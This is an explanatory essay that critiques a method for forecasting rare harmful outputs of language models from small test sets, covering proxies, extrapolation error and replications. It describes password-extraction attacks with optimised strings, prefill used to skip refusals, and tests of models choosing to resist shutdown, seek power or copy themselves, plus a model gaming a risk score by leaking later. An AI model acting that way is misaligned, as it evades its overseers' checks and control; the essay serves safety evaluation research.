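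Fitting the line to ten points is a compromise. More points would make it less sensitive to chance, but they would come from closer to the middle of the distribution, where the curve may bend. Schwarzer and Niekum tried different numbers of points on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, forecasting the highest score among ten times as many conversations as they used for the fit. One score measured how improbable the wording of each reply was under a small model. With ten points, the average forecast was too high by about half the amount the highest score rises when the number of conversations grows tenfold. With 500 points, it was too high by nearly three times that amount. When the score was the length of the reply, the forecasts went from too high to too low as the number of points grew, so no single number of points suits every kind of score.

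### Whether the line continues

In Anthropic's summary of the work, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how extrapolation can fail. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer, a thin band where the temperature drops sharply, and cold water of nearly constant temperature below. Readings from the top few metres would not show the drop or the levelling off.

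Harm scores can level off as well. Schwarzer and Niekum fitted lines to 5,000 WildChat conversations and forecast the highest score among 50,000. For three of their measures (reply length, a toxicity classifier's rating, and the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word), the tail seemed to approach an upper limit that the ten fitted points did not reach. Extending a straight line past the point where scores level off gives a forecast that is too high. On average, the toxicity forecast was too high by about as much as the highest score rises with ten times as many conversations. The offensive-word measure, the closest of the three to a harm probability, had a small average error, but apparently only because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

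A sharp rise is more dangerous because it makes the forecast too low. Suppose that, much as in set B, one user in 10,000 asks for a Hawaiian pizza, and nearly every recipe for it includes pineapple. The test will probably miss those requests. If it does, the line in the worked example will still forecast a worst harm probability of 0.017 among 100,000 queries, but the true figure will almost certainly be close to 1.

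Schwarzer and Niekum produced this failure deliberately. They put a secret password in a small model's system prompt, told the model never to reveal it, and measured the probability that its reply would begin with the password. Most of their queries were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but a few were strings optimised by a computer search to do so. In one example, the fitted points included only ordinary attempts. The fitted line forecast that the worst query would have a 35% chance of causing a leak, but the actual worst query had a 93% chance.

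To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that lines fitted to small samples of its scores predict the scores in larger samples. Without restrictions, this training often made models more predictable by raising their risk scores, so they blocked changes that would raise them. With that restriction, training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4-fold in one with 8 billion, where the error was smaller to begin with. Because the training used examples of the rare attacks, it offers little protection against a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

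### Whether test and deployment queries match

The method requires test and deployment queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by generating one large pool of queries for each topic and splitting it at random. For the harmful requests, a single model wrote each topic's entire pool from one set of instructions. Real traffic is far more varied, so a small test is more likely to miss some rare type of query.

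They reply that for many risks, past queries should resemble future ones, so a developer can build the test from earlier usage or a small trial release. They concede that this does not cover changes over time, attackers who adapt to the model, or users who find new applications as models improve. They also propose repeating the forecast during deployment and checking whether the latest scores still follow the line. This is probably their most useful suggestion, since it replaces one long extrapolation with a series of short ones, but it does not help with a harm so severe that the first case is a catastrophe.

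Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, note that each point on the line comes from a different query, so the power law may have more to do with the mix of queries in the dataset than with the distribution of a model's outputs in any one situation. This does not invalidate a forecast for that mix, but a developer cannot apply the slope from one set of queries to another, even with the same model.

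### The missing margin of error

Jones and colleagues give each forecast as a single number. They note that the result is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and they leave uncertainty estimates to later work. A rough calculation shows that the margins would be wide. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the standard estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the pizza example, if the value at 1,000 queries stays fixed but the scores rise a third more slowly or a third faster, the forecast for 100,000 queries changes from 0.017 to 0.005 or 0.044, respectively. The value at 1,000 queries is also uncertain, because the worst query varies so much from one draw to the next.

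The fitting procedure also biases forecasts upward, partly because least squares treats the scores as exact and the survival probabilities as noisy, when only the scores vary from test to test. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the size of this bias for a straight tail, ten points and a deployment 100 times the size of the test. With the slope of the pizza example, the average forecast score would correspond to a harm probability of about 0.06 instead of 0.017. The bias grows with the length of the extrapolation, which fits Jones and colleagues' remark that their overestimates did too. An upward bias errs on the safe side, but it may not make up for a type of query that the test missed.

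All these margins widen as the forecast extends further beyond the test. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude and suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. But forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, based on points that span only one. In the pizza example, the forecast probability of harm at a billion queries is 45%, and changing the slope by a third, as before, moves it to 16% or 70%.

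## Fixed sentences and keywords as proxies for harm

The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates the number that the tester measures for each query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured a proxy that takes little compute instead of the harm probability, so they forecast how the proxy grows with the number of queries. These forecasts apply to harm only if the proxy and the harm probability are closely related among the riskiest queries.

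### The four proxies

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues wrote a short sentence containing hazardous information and picked a keyword from it, such as a necessary ingredient. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without the usual refusals then wrote 100,000 queries per substance to draw out that information. The researchers discarded queries that already contained the keyword, since a realistic attacker would not know it yet.

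As a harmless example, suppose a company uses a language model as a quiz host and instructs it never to give away an answer. One of the answers is Canberra, the capital of Australia, and any output that gives it away counts as "harmful". The table shows what each of the four proxies would be in this example.

| Proxy | Quiz version | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Probability that the output begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra" | One pass through the model |
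| Keyword after an opening | Probability that "Canberra" comes next, if the output already begins "The capital of Australia is" | One pass |
| Keyword in sampled outputs | Share of sampled outputs that contain "Canberra" | Hundreds of outputs |
| Answer letter | Probability of the letter A, when the question is whether to (A) tell a contestant the answer or (B) keep it secret | One pass |

Jones and colleagues used the probability of the fixed sentence to forecast worst-query risk and aggregate risk. These probabilities were too small for forecasting behaviour frequency, where the lowest threshold was 0.1, so they used the probability of the keyword after an opening instead. They counted keywords in sampled outputs only in a smaller check, because sampling takes a lot of compute.

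Jones and colleagues used the answer letter in a separate set of experiments on misaligned actions. They had Claude write 107 questions with two options each, such as whether to accept or resist a temporary shutdown. The queries used about 100,000 different system prompts, which described the model as an assistant in various fields and with various personalities. Each input ended with the start of the model's answer, "My answer is option (", so that the next token would be the letter.

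Results based on fixed sentences or keywords do not measure how often users would get harmful help. In the experiments on dangerous substances, the aggregate risk is the chance that at least one output matches the exact target sentence. The behaviour frequency at a threshold of 0.5 is the share of queries for which the model, when given the opening words, adds the keyword more than half the time.

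### Why one pass is enough

The probability of a sentence w₁ w₂ … w_T in answer to a query x follows from the chain rule:

P(w₁ … w_T | x) = P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(w_T | x, w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Generating text takes one run of the model per token, but scoring a sentence that the tester already has takes only one run. The tester feeds in the query and the sentence together, and the model computes a distribution over the next token at every position in parallel. The tester then looks up the probability of each token in the sentence and multiplies these probabilities.

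Here is an invented example for the quiz host, treating each word as one token:

| Token | Probability, given everything before it |
|---|---|
| The | 0.002 |
| capital | 0.30 |
| of | 0.98 |
| Australia | 0.95 |
| is | 0.90 |
| Canberra | 0.60 |

The fixed-sentence proxy is the product of all six numbers, about 0.0003. The keyword proxy is the last number alone, 0.60. The same pass gives both, and they differ by a factor of 2,000 because the model usually starts its output with a refusal and rarely with "The capital of Australia is".

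The product of the sentence's token probabilities is the probability that the output begins with that sentence, whatever follows it. It is exact, apart from rounding, and needs no sampling or judge.

### How each proxy can fail

A fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same information. If the quiz host said "Canberra is Australia's capital", or put "Sure!" in front of the target sentence, the output would not count. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

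Research on memorised text shows that measuring only one fixed sentence can miss much of the probability of an output and its close variants. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely models are to reproduce passages from their training data. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the model Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing with the exact original wording. Including two slightly different continuations raised the total to 35.8%. For some passages, the exact wording had no chance of appearing, while near-copies had a combined probability of more than 85%. A fixed sentence should work better for memorised text, where the model has learned one particular wording, than for answers to open questions, which can take many more forms.

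The probability of a fixed sentence also depends on its length. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so two testers will get different values from the same model if one writes a short sentence for a harm and the other writes a long one. The proxy is also a poor way to compare models, because one model can score lower than another merely because it tends to word the same harmful content differently.

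The fixed-sentence probability leaves out other wordings, so it is a lower bound on the harm probability, but only if the judge would label every output that begins with the sentence as harmful. That holds for the quiz, where the sentence gives away the answer whatever comes next. It is less certain for a single fact about a dangerous substance, because a judge that checks for usable instructions might label one line harmless. The proxy could then be higher than the harm probability.

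The keyword proxy has a different problem. As Jones and colleagues note, it requires the user to write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from there, which Anthropic's documentation calls prefill. Some models no longer allow this. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1, a request with a prefilled answer returns an error. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still prefill its answers. Without prefill, the model must produce the opening itself, and that is where it would normally refuse. The 60% in the quiz example may therefore reflect little more than the model's knowledge of Australia's capital, rather than how likely a user who can't prefill is to get that answer.

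Counting keywords in sampled outputs comes closest to measuring the harm probability, as Jones and colleagues say, because it catches any wording that includes the keyword, anywhere in the output. But checking for a keyword is a very simple way to judge harm, and it makes errors in both directions. If the quiz host answers "I can't say whether it's Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne", the output counts as harmful although it doesn't reveal the answer. The reply "the city on Lake Burley Griffin" counts as harmless, even though a contestant could look it up in seconds. Several of the keywords Jones and colleagues chose are everyday words that could easily appear in a harmless output.

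The probability of an answer letter is exactly the probability that the model chooses that letter after that opening, but it may not match what the model would write in answer to the same question. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two for models trained to follow instructions and found that the first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the written answers, especially on sensitive topics where the model was likely to refuse. The first-token probabilities also depended more on the format of the prompt and showed a stronger bias toward particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports such mismatches, with an example from Llama 2. Jones and colleagues supplied the words "My answer is option (", which kept the model from starting with something other than a letter but also kept it from refusing, asking a question or rejecting both options. Choosing "resist the shutdown" on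 a test is also different from resisting a shutdown, and Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions might not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts.

Newer models add a difficulty for all three one-pass proxies, because they write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. The probability of an answer a is then a sum over every possible chain r:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

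A single pass cannot compute this sum. A tester can sample some chains, score the sentence after each one and take the average, but this brings back the extra compute that sampling needs, and it can miss a rare chain that leads to a harmful answer. Testers cannot always switch the reasoning off; according to Anthropic's guide, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that try to do so. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their estimates by treating the chain and the answer as one output.

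### From a proxy to harm

To treat a forecast of the proxy as a forecast of harm, we need three premises, which Jones and colleagues leave implicit:

1. The queries with the highest proxy values also have the highest harm probabilities.
2. The proxy has a stable relation to the harm probability, so that a forecast of one can be converted into a forecast of the other.
3. The two have tails of the same shape, so that if a straight line fits one, it fits the other.

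For the Gumbel-tail method, a proxy needs to rank the top queries the same way the harm probability does. The method uses only the ten highest values, so a good correlation across all queries is not enough.

The probability of a fixed sentence may not be a reliable proxy across queries, because the wording of a query affects the form of the answer as well as the chance of getting one. If a contestant asks the quiz host to reply in one plain sentence, the target sentence becomes more likely even if the host is no more willing to help. If the contestant asks for a limerick, the target sentence becomes almost impossible, so the proxy value is near zero even when the host's limerick gives the answer, Canberra. Jones and colleagues asked for a suitable tone, style and perspective in each query, so the answers probably varied in form too.

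Schwarzer and Niekum's password experiments provide some direct evidence of how much such a proxy can miss. Their risk score was the probability that a reply would begin with the password. They sampled 8,064 full replies from a model with 4 billion parameters and found the password in 388. In 170 of those, or 44%, it appeared only later in the reply, where the score could not detect it. This would matter little if the score missed the same share of leaks for every query. But if some attacks mostly produce late leaks, the score will rank them too low, and the overall share does not show whether that happened.

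The obvious way to test the proxy is to compute it and a sampled harm rate for the same queries on the same model, then compare which queries rank highest on each. Jones and colleagues did not run experiments that allow this comparison, because they scored fixed sentences on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, but sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

**Can a forecast of the proxy be converted into a forecast of harm?** The simplest relation between the two would be a constant factor. Suppose that whenever the quiz host gives the answer away, it has a one in 100 chance of using the target sentence, whatever the query. The probability of harm is then 100 times the proxy for every query. Ranking queries by the proxy gives the same order as ranking them by the probability of harm, and it may seem that the forecast will just be 100 times too low.

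Even if harm is always 100 times as probable as the proxy, the forecasts will not differ by that same factor, because the method fits a line to the double logarithm of the probability. If the values in the earlier pizza example, 10⁻⁶ at 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ at 1,000, were for a proxy, the true harm probabilities would be 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Multiplying a probability by 100 subtracts 4.6 from −ln p, so −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2 for the proxy and from 9.2 to 4.6 for harm. That is a drop of a third for the proxy and a half for harm with the same tenfold increase in queries. The slope a of the fitted line therefore changes from −5.68 to −3.32, which changes the forecasts.

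| Queries | Forecast from the proxy | Forecast from true harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | 0.10 | 46 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.32 | 19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | 0.56 | 9 |

At 100,000 queries, the forecast is 0.32 instead of 0.017. A developer who knew about the factor of 100 could not correct the error by multiplying the final forecast, since 100 × 0.017 is 1.7 and a probability cannot exceed 1. The developer would have to know the factor and apply it before the fit.

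The difference is much larger for behaviour frequency. The line fitted to the proxy reaches 0.5 at about 2.4 billion queries, and the line fitted to true harm reaches it at about 540,000. For the same model, the share of queries that work at least half the time therefore seems to be one in 2.4 billion or one in 540,000, depending on which line the developer uses.

If the harm probability were always a fixed power of the proxy, such as its square root, every score would shift by the same amount and the slope would not change. The developer could then apply the same power to the final forecast. But there is no obvious reason to expect a power relation. We would expect a constant factor if the query affected whether the model helped but not how it worded its help. In practice the factor probably varies from query to query, for the reasons given above, in which case no single correction works.

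A proxy that is a lower bound for every query can still give a forecast that is too high. Suppose the true harm probability is 0.0005 at 100 queries and 0.001 at 1,000, while the proxy is 10⁻⁸ at 100 and 0.001 at 1,000. The proxy is never above the harm probability in the test, but its line is so much steeper that extending it gives a forecast of 0.38 at 100,000 queries, compared with 0.0033 from the true values. A developer therefore cannot treat a forecast from a fixed sentence as a minimum.

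If the probability of harm is always 100 times the proxy, the tails of the two distributions cannot both be straight. Suppose the harm tail is straight. Harm cannot exceed 100%, so the proxy must level off below 0.01, and a straight line fitted to its test values will overshoot. In the example, that line forecasts a proxy value of 0.017 at 100,000 queries, but the true value would be 0.0032. If the proxy tail is straight instead, harm would reach 100% at about 51,000 queries, and the factor of 100 would have to shrink from there on.

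Small changes to a score can also alter the tail of its distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum scored the same sample of nearly 200,000 WildChat replies in two ways, first by how improbable the wording was in total and then by that total divided by the number of tokens in the reply. On average, the forecast was too low for the total score and too high for the per-token score. A fixed sentence and a judge's verdict differ far more than these two scores do.

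Many of the tails in Jones and colleagues' sampled outputs were also roughly straight, which supports the premise and suggests that the method can work on measures closer to harm. But two roughly straight tails can have different slopes, as the table shows, so a forecast of harm has to use the slope from the harm data.

### The case for proxies

The strongest reason for using proxies is that they take less compute. Jones and colleagues generated nearly two million queries for the 19 substances. Scoring a fixed sentence takes one pass per query for each model, while sampling even 100 outputs per query would require 190 million outputs per model. Estimating very small probabilities would require far more outputs.

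Sampling also takes a lot of computation when the target is memorised text. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 would take about 100,000 samples per passage. Scoring every near-copy separately is impractical, because a passage of 50 tokens has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two places. They instead build up many likely continuations token by token, keeping only the 20 most probable at each step, and then add up the exact probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. This gives a lower bound that covers many wordings and takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. In one test with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound was 89% of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples.

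A similar search might improve on the single fixed sentence, but it would probably work less well for harmful requests. It would return almost only refusals, because those are the most likely answers to a harmful request, whereas the most likely continuations of a memorised passage are copies of it.

Exact values also keep sampling noise out of the forecast. Suppose 1,000 queries all have a harm probability of 1%, and testers sample 100 outputs for each. By chance, the highest measured share will typically be 5% or 6%, and the ten highest will look like a rising tail even though the queries are all equally risky. The Gumbel-tail method would extrapolate from that false tail. A proxy computed in one pass has no sampling noise, and because it needs no judge, it also avoids a judge's false positives.

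This makes proxies well suited to testing the extrapolation itself, which is the reason Jones and colleagues give for using them. They could compute the proxy for every query in a simulated deployment and compare the actual maximum with the forecast, knowing that noisy measurements could not explain any error. But the forecast and the actual maximum are both values of the proxy, so they can match perfectly while both miss the worst query. For example, if one quiz query in 10,000 asks for a limerick and always gets the answer, the proxy will be close to zero for that query in both the test and the deployment.

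Pernice and Aranguri object that the scaling may reflect the spread of queries more than the model's outputs in any one situation. This objection is especially strong for the fixed sentence, because the output is the same for every point on the line and only the query changes. A straight tail therefore shows how likely that sentence is under different queries. It doesn't show how probability is divided among all the other harmful outputs to the same query, which determines the harm probability. Pernice and Aranguri consider the two problems complementary, which seems right, because a forecast needs both the spread across queries and a sound estimate for each query. Jones and colleagues' contribution concerns the spread.

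A proxy can also become a worse measure of harm once developers train against it. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in the reply. They sampled 8,064 full replies from each of their trained models and found no leaks. A developer who trains a model on a published list of target sentences would need a similar check, because the easiest way for the model to make a sentence less likely is to phrase the same content differently.

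The Gumbel-tail method does not require a proxy. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure the harm probability itself, and Angell and colleagues present their estimates as a replacement for the handwritten sentences. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same use for its own estimates of rare outputs. Each approach would change only the first step of the forecast, but that can change the result from 1.7% to 32%, as in the factor-of-100 example.

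## How accurate the proxy-based forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method by making a forecast from a small part of a large pool of queries and comparing it with results from the queries they had set aside, which made up most of the pool. Most of these tests compared forecast and actual values of the same proxy, so they show how well the method extrapolates a proxy, not how well it forecasts harm.

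The main reported measure of accuracy is log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. A log error of 1 means that the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of 10, and a log error of 2 means a factor of 100.

### Forecasts for dangerous substances

The largest experiments used the 19 pools of 100,000 queries, one for each dangerous substance. For worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of the target sentence among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the two base models Anthropic had trained them from. The table compares the errors of the Gumbel-tail method with those of the log-normal baseline, which extrapolates from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores. The factors are the same errors converted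 from logarithms.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail log error | Factor | Log-normal log error | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 | 47 | 2.37 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 | 6 | 3.66 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk (tests of 1,000) | 1.29 | 19 | 2.52 | 330 |

The Gumbel-tail method was more accurate on all three measures, but a factor of 47 is still a large error. If the forecast worst-query risk is one in 1,000, an error of that size puts the true figure at about one in 20 or one in 50,000. The average absolute errors for worst-query risk were all below 0.02, but only because the probability that a model produces an exact sentence tends to be tiny.

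Larger tests helped. The next table shows the Gumbel-tail method's mean log error for worst-query risk at some of the deployment sizes.

| Queries in the test | 10,000 in deployment | 50,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.51 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.21 |

Averaged over all nine deployment sizes, the error fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 test queries to about 22 with 1,000. The baseline's error fell only from about 260 to 210. With the smallest test and the smallest deployment, the baseline's error was slightly lower, at 2.10 against 2.15.

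For every test size, the error is lower at 90,000 queries, the last column, than at 80,000, even though forecasting further ahead should be harder. Chance may explain part of this. Jones and colleagues divided each pool into as many separate pairs of test and deployment sets as would fit. A pool of 100,000 queries holds nine pairs with a deployment of 10,000, but only one pair once the deployment reaches 50,000. With 19 substances and four models, each figure from 50,000 upwards comes from at most 76 forecasts, and the four forecasts for a substance share the same queries. The researchers had also discarded queries that contained the keyword, which may have left some pools too small for the last column and so changed the mix of substances.

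### Why most forecasts were close but the average error was large

Jones and colleagues begin their summary for Anthropic with a result from this end of the range. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk, compared with 72% across all settings. If the 86% covers one forecast for each substance and model, that is about 65 of 76 forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 92%. The interval is wider if we allow for the shared queries.

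Although 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the average error was a factor of 47, so the remaining forecasts must have been very wrong. A forecast within a factor of ten has a log error of at most 1. Even if all of the 72% had an error of exactly 1, the other 28% would have to average 3.4, or a factor of about 2,500, to produce the overall mean of 1.67. Many of the 72% must have had smaller errors, so the average for the other 28% was probably even higher. The same holds near the headline setting, where the mean log error was 1.21 for 1,000 test queries and a deployment of 90,000. If 86% of those forecasts were also within a factor of ten, the rest were off by a factor of at least 300 on average.

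Some of these misses may not matter. A forecast of 10⁻¹⁵ for a true value of 10⁻¹² is a thousand times too low, but no developer would act differently on the two numbers. A forecast of 10⁻⁴ for a true value of 10⁻¹ has the same log error and could lead to a disastrous release. The averages combine both kinds of miss, so they don't show how often a forecast would have misled a developer.

### Forecasts that were too low

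Overestimating the risk may lead a developer to spend time and money on unnecessary safeguards, but underestimating it can lead the developer to release a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues therefore also counted how often each method underestimated the worst-query risk. The Gumbel-tail method did so in 34% of cases and the log-normal baseline in 72%, and the baseline's underestimates tended to be larger.

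The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of the tail quantile would be too low about 63% of the time, so these forecasts clearly leaned high, in line with the fitting procedure's upward bias. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but a developer who made one forecast for each of the 19 substances could still expect six or seven to be too low. A safety margin would help only if it covered the worst misses, and the share of underestimates does not measure how large those misses were.

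### Behaviour frequency and aggregate risk

For behaviour frequency, where the proxy was the keyword after a supplied opening, Jones and colleagues drew 1,000 random tests for each substance. The baseline's errors here were three to four orders of magnitude, much larger than for worst-query risk, because the highest probabilities rise slowly as the number of queries grows. A forecast curve that is only slightly too low may therefore not reach the threshold until there are thousands of times more queries.

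The comparison with the baseline makes the Gumbel-tail method look better than it was. Jones and colleagues made a forecast only when the true frequency was below one in m, where m is the number of queries in the test. The lowest nonzero frequency in a pool of 100,000 queries is one in 100,000, so for a test of 1,000 queries the true frequency had to be between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Always guessing one in 10,000 would never be wrong by more than a factor of ten. If the true frequencies were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, this guess would have a mean log error of 0.5, compared with 0.76 for the Gumbel-tail method. The guess depends on knowing the size of the pool, so it is not a real forecasting method, but it shows that an error below 1 was not hard to achieve in this test. Forecasts that were too low could be wrong by any amount, which put the baseline at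 a particular disadvantage.

Averaging the logarithms of the forecasts from all the random tests cut the Gumbel-tail method's mean error from 0.80 to 0.38, so about half the error came from which queries were in the test. A developer cannot remove that part of the error this way, because 1,000 tests of 1,000 queries would take a million queries, ten times the whole pool. The baseline's error fell only from 3.66 to 3.45, so nearly all of it was systematic.

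The aggregate-risk forecasts covered deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries, the largest in any of the experiments. With tests of 1,000 queries, the Gumbel-tail method's mean log error rose only from 1.14 for deployments of 10,000 queries to 1.36 for deployments of 500,000. However, Jones and colleagues simulated these deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries. A simulated deployment of 500,000 therefore contains many repeats, and it can't include the still more dangerous queries that a real deployment of that size might contain. They note that this slightly underestimates the true risk above 100,000 queries. The underestimate would be large if the missing queries were of a rare and much more dangerous kind.

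### Sampled outputs in place of fixed sentences

In their smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues counted keywords in sampled outputs. To select cases where a forecast would be useful, they first tried 100 queries for each substance and dropped the substance if any query produced the keyword at least half the time. They then used 10,000 queries for each case and sampled 100 outputs per query, or 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced the keyword. They also added a second, harder set of queries that each had to include the forbidden question itself.

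Forecasts made from 100–1,000 queries for deployments of 1,000–10,000 queries had a mean log error of 0.17 for worst-query risk, a factor of about 1.5. The mean absolute error is given as 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix. The 0.172 may be a slip, since it is so close to the log error.

The log error of 0.17 for the sampled forecasts is not comparable with the 1.67 for fixed sentences, because the sampled forecasts involved much larger probabilities. If a forecast is 0.30 and the true value is 0.45, the log error is only 0.18, although the forecast is off by 15 percentage points. For a fixed sentence, a forecast of one in a billion and a true value of 50 in a billion give a log error of 1.7 but almost no absolute error. The sampled forecasts had larger absolute errors, at 0.12 or 0.172 compared with less than 0.02 for fixed sentences. They also covered a shorter range. The longest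 extended from 100 queries to 10,000, and some deployments were no larger than the test.

To compare forecasts on the same data, Jones and colleagues used the highest value in the test as the baseline forecast, because too many queries had never produced the keyword for the log-normal baseline to work. The highest-value forecast had a mean log error of 0.47, a factor of three, and an absolute error of 0.29. The Gumbel-tail method captured much of the growth beyond the test, which is good evidence that it can work on sampled outputs as well as on exact probabilities.

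The cases that matter most to a developer are those in which every test query stays below 0.5 but some deployment query exceeds it. In these cases, the highest test value was too low by 0.57 on average, while the Gumbel-tail forecasts had a mean absolute error of 0.16. The forecasts correctly predicted a value above 0.5 in 75% of them. A method that always predicted a crossing would catch every one, so to judge the 75% we would also need to know how often the forecasts predicted a crossing that did not happen, which Jones and colleagues do not report.

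The behaviour-frequency forecasts in this experiment had a mean log error of 0.76, about the same as the forecasts for keywords after a supplied opening. All these tests checked only whether a keyword appeared, so they do not show how well the method forecasts the verdicts of a judge that reads the whole output.

### Misaligned actions

The experiments on misaligned actions used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 107 two-option questions, 41 about seeking power, 33 about self-preservation and 33 about the model copying itself or important information elsewhere. The tests and deployments consisted of different system prompts, and the forecast was the highest probability of the misaligned answer to a question under any of them. None of the prompts was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

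Over all questions, the mean absolute error was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the baseline, which Jones and colleagues describe in their summary as 2.5 times lower error. These averages include questions for which some system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. The highest probability for those questions is between 0.5 and 1, which leaves less room for error. On the questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 0.5, the error was 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the baseline, so the method's advantage is much smaller in the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

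One question is a poor measure of a tendency such as power-seeking, so Jones and colleagues also combined the answers to ten random questions on one theme into a single score for each system prompt. Neither method was clearly better on these scores. The Gumbel-tail method had a larger absolute error (0.07 against 0.06) but a smaller log error (0.10 against 0.14).

For behaviour frequency, the mean log error was 1.05, or a factor of 11, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. The error was about the same with 100 system prompts (1.05) as with 1,000 (1.03). The forecasts of the highest probability for a single question again tended to be too high. They were too low in 24% of cases, whereas the baseline was too low in about 90% of cases with tests of 100 or 200 prompts.

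### Choosing between two red-teaming models

Developers often use one language model to write attacks on another, a practice called automated red-teaming. With a fixed budget, they can buy many attacks from a cheaper model or fewer from a better one. Jones and colleagues tested whether forecasts could guide this choice, using Claude 3.5 Haiku as the cheaper model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the better one, which they assumed to cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. They used 100 to 1,000 queries written by each model to forecast which model would, for the same money, produce the query most likely to elicit the target sentence.

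The forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that was more often the right choice would have succeeded 54% of the time, so the gain was modest. Many of the wrong choices mattered little because the two options were often nearly equal. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a constant choice would have been right in the same cases.

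The method's upward bias, which grows with the length of the extrapolation, may have affected these choices. For the same budget, the forecast for Haiku has to extend 10 to 100 times further than the one for Sonnet, so the bias would favour Haiku.

### Tests on other models and real prompts

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on dangerous substances. Schwarzer and Niekum replaced them with their password game because a replication would have required publishing potentially hazardous material. They also tested the forecasts on 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. Their score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with a word from a list of offensive terms. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

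For every model, the median forecast was too low at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the median forecast was too low by a factor ranging from 5 (Gemma 3 1B) to 246 (Gemma 3 27B). The error did not rise or fall steadily with model size.

These results are a serious warning, but they probably exaggerate the problem. Each forecast came from only 44 prompts, fewer than half the number in Jones and colleagues' smallest test. The ten highest scores were therefore the top 23% of the test, which is too large a share to represent the tail well. Schwarzer and Niekum also selected the worst deployment size for each model, and the first word of a reply is a narrow measure of harm.

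The WildChat forecasts from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, which used a similar score and one small Qwen3 model, had a small average error. When the test had 1,000 prompts and the deployment had ten times as many, the average forecast was too low by about as much as the highest score rises when the number of prompts grows tenfold. When the test had 25,000 prompts, the average forecast was too high by about one and a half times that amount. The direction of the error depended on the size of the test, even for one model and one kind of score, so a developer can't assume that forecasts will tend to be too high just because they did for the Claude models.

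### Changed queries and larger deployments

Jones and colleagues did not measure what happens when users send different queries from those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum created one such mismatch in the password game by drawing the test only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment from the others. The typical error (the root mean square of the log errors) rose from 1.75 to 3.7, or from a factor of about 57 to about 5,000. The error was already high without the mismatch because they had built the game so that small tests would usually miss its rarest attacks.

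They also proved that the risk scores of test and deployment queries can have almost identical distributions by two standard measures of difference, even when their highest scores are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. One dangerous query in a million barely changes the overall distribution but determines the worst case. A developer who finds that test scores resemble those from early usage may therefore have checked only the common queries.

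Jones and colleagues did not compare any forecast with real traffic, and they list more natural queries as a topic for future work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) checked OpenAI's forecasts of average misbehaviour rates against real ChatGPT conversations.

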